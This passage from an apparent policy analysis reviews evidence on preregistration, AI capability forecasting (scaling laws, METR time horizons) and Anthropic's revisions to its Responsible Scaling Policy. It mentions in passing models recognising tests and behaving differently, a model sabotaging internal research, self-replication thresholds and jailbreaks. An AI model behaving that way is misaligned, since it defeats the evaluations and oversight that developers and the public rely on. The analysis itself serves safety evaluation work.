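*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tried to isolate the effect of preregistration itself. It left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies from the same years that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were slightly smaller with preregistration, but the difference was not statistically significant. Preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), and their researchers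 more often calculated in advance how many people they needed.

That null result has weaknesses. Van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered papers, but nearly every reported result in the others, because papers without a preregistration seldom make clear which hypothesis is the main one. Researchers who choose to preregister may also already be more careful. Still, if writing down a plan were enough to stop people from finding what they hoped to find, some difference between the two groups should probably have appeared.

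Much of the benefit of registered reports probably comes from the journal, where somebody outside the project checks the plan and agrees in advance to publish whatever the result. A developer that files an evidence plan on its own website has only preregistered its tests, as was done in the 193 preregistered studies. To get closer to a registered report, it would need an outside reviewer to approve the plan before testing and a binding promise to publish the result. Some regulators do something similar when they agree acceptance criteria with a manufacturer in advance.

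### Outcome switching and undisclosed changes

Plans also fail when nobody compares them with the final report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015, comparing the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's earlier protocol or registry entry. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

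An undisclosed change to a trial's outcomes doesn't prove that anyone was hiding a bad result. In an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials where reviewers could judge. But readers of the other half couldn't tell that the switch hadn't favoured significant results.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers broke. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. The registry made it possible to catch the changes, but the people who caught them were volunteers with no power over the journals. An AI developer's evidence plan would need a reader with the time to make the comparison and the authority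 to act on the result.

Psychologists depart from their plans at least as often. *Comparing dream to reality* covers 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. The researchers departed from the plan in all but two of them, and fully disclosed the departures in only one. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

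### Committing before the next model exists

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, which is a problem for experiments on AI models. Once a company has released a model, a researcher can query it as often as they like, pick the version of the experiment that worked, and register a plan for it as if they had not yet run it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result.) The researcher refines the method on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and waits. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration, because nobody outside the AI companies can have tuned the method to that model.

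Testing the idea required questions with known answers. In one task, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. As far as anyone knows, people wrote all of them, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the other task, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. The days were arbitrary, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find many AI reviews in the first task and evidence that a diet works in the second.

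Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of each task. Some included leading hints or worked examples, some changed the randomness of the model's answers, and some gave the model ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released. Across 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, successful hacks failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%).

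Fourteen of those models were already out when the team registered its own study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model released after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok. Thomas and colleagues disclose in a footnote that GPT 5.4 was not on their registered list of pilot models. Using it did not make their result look better. If they had started from GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model on the list, the five hacks that worked on it would all have failed.

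They also tested the protocol against more sophisticated cheating. Even when a researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, the protocol blocked at least 60% of hacks. When all the models came from one company, it blocked at least half, though there were very few cases. When they built a real effect into the diary data, the next model confirmed it about as often as a repeat run on the same model would have. The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days.

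Waiting for a newer model would not have prevented false results without the commitment. Five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced a false result on Grok 4.20, so a researcher who waited for Grok and then searched would have found one. Four of the six later models had at least one configuration that produced a false result.

It is less clear how much of what the protocol stopped was deliberate manipulation and how much was luck. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary runs (24%) reached it. A configuration picked at random would therefore have failed on 76% of runs, slightly more than the 72.7% of hacks that failed on the next model. So on the diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was almost no more likely than any other to work on the next. On the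 reviews it was more likely, since 26% of hacks carried over but only about 12% of all runs reached the threshold. The protocol is therefore very good at removing lucky results and somewhat worse at removing a bias that several models share.

### What the study leaves open about danger evaluations

That difference matters a great deal for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer gives its models poor tools in a hacking test, so that they all score below their real ability. The same fault would carry over to tests of later models. Registering the test in advance would commit the developer to the faulty setup without correcting it.

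Thomas and colleagues also used each new model to measure a fact that stayed the same, whereas a danger evaluation measures the new model itself. If an old model fails a test and the new one passes, that may be because the new one is more capable. The false results in the study were effects that didn't exist, which the hypothetical researcher wanted to find. A developer under commercial pressure would instead want to miss a real danger.

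The models in the study also had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. The study provides no evidence about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Outside researchers can't get early access to the next model, but its developer can test saved copies during training.

If a developer registers its evidence plan before training, an outsider can confirm that no results from the new model existed at the time, because the model did not exist. With a plan registered after training, the outsider has to take the developer's word that nobody had run the tests. This is probably the best argument in the scientific evidence for fixing the plan before training rather than just before evaluation. The developer could still have seen results from earlier models before writing the plan.

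### Templates for AI experiments

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that these experiments need preregistration more than most because researchers have many reasonable design choices and can try each one at almost no cost. Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Varying the model, the prompt, the question, the way the number was presented and the rule for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked a defensible version to show that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they shift their estimates away from the number.

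Researchers using Vaccaro's template must give the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the compute limits. They must also say how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. If they plan to try several models or prompts, they have to list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They also have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. Thomas and colleagues offer a similar template, with added rules for deciding which future models are eligible and when to discard one that gives too many invalid answers.

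Both templates are for behavioural research, but a developer could adapt them to a danger evaluation. Its evidence plan would then state:

- which saved copy of the model the testers will use, or the rule for choosing one
- the tasks, tools and computing budget for each attempt
- how testers will score refusals, since a capable model that refuses can look like a weak one
- the score that counts as over the threshold, and how to combine results that disagree
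- which setups the developer has already tried on earlier models, and what it found

Elicitation is the hardest part to fix in advance, because nobody knows which prompts will bring out the most in a model that doesn't exist yet. Vaccaro allows for staged plans, in which researchers write down rules for changing course, such as giving the model more context if a pilot shows accuracy below 20% and switching to harder questions if it is above 90%. A developer could let testers change the prompts freely so long as they report the highest score they reach. Freedom to search was harmful in the example of the five setups because the developer reported the most reassuring result, whereas good elicitation requires searching for the most alarming one.

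Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and listed what a good report should contain, including preregistration of the design and a protocol written before the run. Their public platform leaves these two items to separate registries, since evaluators rarely publish them and a form full of blanks would discourage people. This is practical, but readers of the platform see an evaluation's results without seeing what its designers had planned. Even the results are hard to check, because 96.5% of those Reuel and colleagues examined, across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

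### Locked specifications with visible amendments

A developer that commits early will sometimes find that its plan was wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows one way to correct a plan without hiding the original. Zhang asked models to work out the laws of imaginary worlds from descriptions of everyday events. Before generating any data for a world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. An automatic check rejects any edit that doesn't match the hash.

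If Zhang later finds a real flaw, the old file stays in place. The new version gets its own hash, and any results under it carry a note about the change. Readers can then compare the two versions and see where Zhang guessed wrong. For the hardest world, Zhang predicted in the locked file that models would most often fail by inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, to explain what they saw. That happened in only one of eight failures at the first stage.

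A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not when that was or what the author already knew. A repository's owner can also rewrite its history. A developer would do better to deposit the hash with a regulator or a public registry when computing it. An outsider would then have the earlier version, its date and the reasons for the change. The method would suit revisions of capability thresholds, which companies such as Anthropic have made, as well as changes to a single test.

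### Objections and replies

Some critics think preregistration gets too much credit. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that it neither guarantees sound statistics nor is necessary for them, and that a researcher who follows a faulty plan exactly can still draw an invalid conclusion. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* calls reforms such as preregistration necessary but not sufficient, because even if every finding held up, psychologists could go on collecting unconnected results without building a theory.

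Both points carry over to AI. A developer can preregister a test that has little to do with real attacks, and recording a bad risk model early does not improve it. The counterargument is that an early plan lets other people find the fault while it is still easy to fix. Some evidence suggests that this works when reviewers are involved. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less original.

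Frequent departures from plans are a more awkward problem. Defenders of preregistration answer that a departure is often right, because the plan may contain a mistake or rest on a false assumption, and they ask only that researchers disclose the change. This is a good answer in principle, but according to the audits, researchers mostly don't disclose their changes. Zhang's automatic check is more promising than another request for honesty, because it makes an undisclosed edit harder.

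Researchers can also cheat by registering many plans and mentioning only the one that succeeded, or by running the experiment before registering it. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries can block near-duplicate plans and make every plan public after a delay. Vaccaro relies on researchers to disclose pilot work and sign a statement that data collection has not begun, but concedes that they can still lie. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a welcome result, and that publishing the code afterwards reveals only the version the researcher kept.

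The most serious worry for safety is that a fixed plan might discourage people from following up surprises. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a new registered study. Danger evaluations need an exception to that rule. If testers find a dangerous ability outside the plan, the developer shouldn't wait for a second study before restricting the model. If an unplanned test makes the model look safe, that result can wait for confirmation, and the test should not replace the planned one.

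## Forecasts of what a model will be able to do

A safety case written before training needs both an evidence plan and a rough prediction of how the model will do on the tests. A developer that plans to use an inability argument is predicting that the model will stay weak, and one that plans to rely on safeguards is predicting how strong they need to be. Developers can predict a model's average error on text very accurately, but particular skills are much harder to predict. Most public forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 were too low.

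### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's loss measures how wrong its guesses about the next piece of text are on average. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training and L(C) is the final loss. The developer trains several small models by the same method, records their losses and finds the values of a, b and c that fit them best. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as computing power grows. The developer then forecasts the large model's loss by putting its planned computing power into the formula.

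Suppose c is 1.5, and the loss is 2.3 with one unit of computing power and 1.9 with 100 units. Multiplying the computing power by 100 has halved the part of the loss above 1.5, from 0.8 to 0.4. The formula predicts that another factor of 100 will halve it again, to 0.2, for a loss of 1.7.

Loss is easy to predict partly because it averages over a huge number of guesses, so oddities in particular subjects mostly cancel out. Developers can also measure it in even very small models. OpenAI's later proposal to compare models by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, takes advantage of this regularity. But a dangerous skill may affect so few of the guesses that a large improvement in it hardly changes the average. And if every small model fails at the skill completely, the developer has no trend to fit a curve to.

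### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

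The second forecast was of a skill, solving the Python programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in training compute, and extrapolated to GPT-4 from models trained with at most one thousandth as much compute. It registered the predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and published the results for the third easiest group, where the prediction was again very accurate. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

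This method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. An inability argument in a safety case is usually about something that current models almost never manage, so it depends on the kind of forecast that OpenAI didn't attempt.

Some trends also change direction. On the Hindsight Neglect task, in which a model must judge whether a past bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, models had been getting worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a very weak result.

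OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would too. Such predictions would be harder to make now than they were for GPT-4, because much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which a forecast of pretraining loss doesn't cover.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent abilities of large language models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on small models give no warning of them. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks, and that the same progress could look smooth under a different measure.

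If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36% and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement in the share of correct steps will therefore look like a sudden jump to a researcher who counts only finished tasks.

This helps forecasters, who can track the steps, but it only partly helps with a safety case, because an attacker needs the whole attack to work. If a developer predicts 90% accuracy per step and the model achieves 95%, the error per step is small, but the model will finish the task almost three times as often as expected.

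Individual skills are harder to predict than averages, even without sudden jumps. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) found that computing power predicted models' combined score on a large collection of tasks, but not their scores on single tasks. A safety case about cyberattacks depends on a fairly small set of skills, so forecasting them is closer to predicting scores on single tasks.

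### Forecasts for agents and rare behaviours

More recent work has tried to forecast how well models will do as agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods on 38 models, using the earlier models to predict the later ones. One of the best methods predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then its test score from that rating. The rating comes from people's votes on which of two answers is better. This method had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 12 for a direct prediction from training compute. Release date may do better because it also reflects improvements in training methods.

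A developer could use this method before training, since it needs only a planned release date. But it predicts what the best model on that date will be able to do, and the developer's own model may be better or worse. Pimpale and colleagues could test the method only over short periods, some just two months long, whereas a safety case may need a forecast a year ahead. Their 95% interval for when agents would match experts at machine-learning research ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

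The forecasts depended heavily on elicitation. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup with the same model solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with their simple tools. A forecast in a safety case therefore has to specify how much elicitation effort it assumes. If a developer bases the forecast on its own quick tests, the predicted date for a capability may be nearly two years after attackers could first achieve it.

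Pimpale and colleagues also warned that nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining. Models that reason at length before answering had only just appeared, and the researchers thought such models might lead to faster progress than they had forecast.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked on predicting failures too rare to show up in a test. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce the harmful behaviour, including prompts that hadn't produced it on the first try. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

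Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts should produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that had tested only 1,000 prompts, once each, would probably have seen no harmful answers.

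When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. In tests of the worst prompt, their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and the tests used attackers who don't adapt. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to a factor of 1,000, but forecasting the risk from a billion real prompts using 10,000 test prompts would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The method also needs a model to test, so a developer can apply it to saved copies during training but not before training starts.

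### METR's time horizons

The most widely used forecasts of agents' abilities extrapolate METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

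According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

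The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

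A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasters' estimates of horizons on METR's scale with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer system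 often has a clear test of success, as METR's tasks do.

### How recent forecasts fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

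Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but often still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected it to be three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached three hours in April, and Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track.

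Todd's explanation is partly that progress had sped up in 2024. He didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number between the old and new trends. He had also misjudged how percentages grow. On a steady trend, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% in the same length of time, where he might have expected it to reach only 12%. A developer extrapolating from low scores on a danger test could easily make the same mistake.

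AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems nobody had solved. A safety case rests on the same assumption if its argument depends on a large gap between succeeding at known exercises and finding new attacks.

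Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They later revised the estimate to about 75%. So a developer can't correct its forecasts just by assuming that forecasts are always too low.

The rate of progress may also change during a training run if AI speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this "very unexpected". In August the most bullish of them had given even odds that AI able to replace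 a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

Most of these forecasters were outsiders. A developer knows far more about its next model because it has the training plan and the results from smaller runs. This information should help it predict loss and common skills, but it helps less with skills that the smaller models lack. Even after testing, a model can surprise its developer. OpenAI's model for long tasks did so in 2026, though more by its behaviour than by its abilities.

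### When the doubling time is wrong

Suppose a developer writes a safety case nine months before its next model will be ready. Its best current model has a time horizon of five hours, and the case assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months. On that assumption, the horizon should grow over the nine months by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, to 12 hours. If it instead doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, to 28 hours.

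The developer has judged its current safeguards too weak for a model with a 20-hour horizon. The table shows how several claims in its safety case would fare.

| Claim in the safety case | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| The new model will stay below 20 hours | True, at about 12 hours | False, at about 28 hours |
| The new model will stay below 50 hours | True, and later models stay below for about 23 months from now | True, but later models stay below for only about 12 months from now |
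| Tests that are reliable up to 16 hours can measure the new model | True | False |
| Stronger safeguards, which take a year to build, will be ready before any model reaches 20 hours | True, with two months to spare | False, by almost five months |
| Only 30 named employees can get access to the weights | Doesn't depend on the forecast | Doesn't depend on the forecast |

The inability claim with a narrow margin fails, and the new model also exceeds the range of the test that should have revealed the failure. The 50-hour claim still holds because it allowed for a tenfold increase. But it would fail if the developer had also underestimated the starting horizon by a factor of 2.3, because the new model would then reach about 65 hours.

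Claims about safeguards are more reliable if the arguments for them don't assume a weak model. A limit on who can access the weights still works when the model is better at programming. However, a more capable model is more attractive to thieves, so a limit of 30 people may be too high. A claim that monitoring software will catch sabotage is less reliable, because the developer probably tested the software on a less capable model.

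After three months, a single measurement could not reliably show the developer which growth rate was correct. The horizon would be 6.7 hours at the slower rate and 8.9 hours at the faster one, but in METR's January 2026 results, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Comparing several models on the same tasks would work better, since some of the errors affect them all equally.

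The developer would do better to write the case for both growth rates from the start and see which claims depend on the slower one. It could then start work on the safeguards sooner, find longer tests, or promise to pause the run at a measured level of ability until the safeguards are ready. If it plans for the faster rate and progress is slower, it will have paid for safeguards several months before it needed them, or delayed a model it could have trained safely.

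## Anthropic's capability thresholds and their revisions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy set capability thresholds for models the company had not yet trained, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026. The old versions are still public, so anyone can check what happened to the early commitments as Anthropic's models approached the thresholds.

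### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its models at the time were ASL-2. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would have security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense.

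Anthropic did not define ASL-4, because it expected any early definition to go out of date. It promised instead to define each level before training models of the level below. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests partway through training, Anthropic would have to define ASL-4 and write tests for its warning signs before continuing. This was a sensible compromise between committing early and committing late, because the company would always have a threshold ready for the next model without needing thresholds for models several generations away.

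Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

To avoid training past a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger starts at 600 units and the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units won't trigger them, but it will at the next test, at 396 units. Its effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish. But the developer has to know how much effective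 compute separates the test from the danger, and developers find such forecasts about specific skills the hardest to make.

Two other details of the 2023 policy became important later. Anthropic said it would not consider other companies' models when judging the risk from its own, because a competitor's dangerous model would not excuse a dangerous one at Anthropic. It also said it could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

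### From fixed tests to a written case

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for automating AI research. It turned the old threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that led to more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought that this level of ability required ASL-3 safeguards.

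The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, though it kept its commitment to thresholds. It explained that its best tests changed often, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early. Instead, it would write a case, partly inspired by safety cases, that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which nobody knew how to measure, and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

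New knowledge explains most of these changes, but the staff time that testing took also played a part. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic elicitation techniques out of others, and not designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold buffer. It then relaxed the rules on the interval and the buffer. Anthropic doubled the interval because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests, which is a better reason than the three-day delay. Outsiders could judge this revision fairly well because the company had published both its reasons and its failures.

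### The loss of the next-level rule

The 2024 version still had no thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic promised that once a model crossed an ASL-3 threshold, it would test the model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, which in practice moved the deadline for defining them from training to release. In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level in advance and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It said the old rule added unnecessary complexity because thresholds do not naturally fall into levels.

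This is a good argument against using a single scale for all subjects, since a model might be close to dangerous in biology and far from it in AI research. It is a weaker argument for dropping the deadline, because Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold in each subject before training a model past the current one. Anthropic more likely dropped the deadline for convenience than because of anything it had learned.

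Few outsiders would have noticed that Anthropic had dropped the commitment. The summary on its website called the update minor and listed the additions, including a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but the removal appeared only in the changelog at the back of the policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to it in May, after Anthropic had released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. A company spokesperson first called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic later replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs.

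Anthropic did write the ASL-4 thresholds seven weeks before it released the model. According to its report on the model's safety tests, the training data included web pages from as late as March 2025, so the company probably wrote the thresholds around the time it trained the model. An outsider can't tell which came first, although the 2023 rule was meant to settle that order.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

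Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not concluded that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the safeguards. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content, monitored users' requests and the model's answers. The company had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit would make them slow to steal and give staff a better chance of noticing. Anthropic said it might remove some of these protections if further testing showed that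 the model did not need them.

The episode is good evidence for committing early. Because the 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the company, uncertain test results led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also been building the safeguards since at least October 2024, when it published its plans for them, so they were ready for the release.

But on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had lowered the security standard for the model in what it called a minor revision. The 2024 version required Anthropic to protect the weights against its own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version widened the exceptions to cover all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included employees with access to systems that process the weights.

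Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people getting help from a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. For automated AI research, it considered the main danger to be a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without any theft.

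Critics thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it. They pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company can't easily defend against them if its standard excludes insiders. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. The critics also worried about later models, because the same standard would apply until a model reached much higher thresholds, and by then the weights would be far more attractive to thieves. They accepted that Anthropic might have complied throughout, perhaps through temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, and that the added risk from Opus 4 was small.

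Anthropic may well be right about jailbreaks and weapons. But its argument didn't depend on anything discovered between October 2024 and May 2025, so new knowledge is unlikely to explain the change. A more likely explanation is that protecting the weights from trusted researchers slows down their work. Outsiders can't confirm this, because only Anthropic knows whether its security met the old standard on 13 May. Its reasons would have been much easier to believe if it had made the same change six months earlier.

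### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate a junior AI researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. It lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation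 had not yet arisen.

The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

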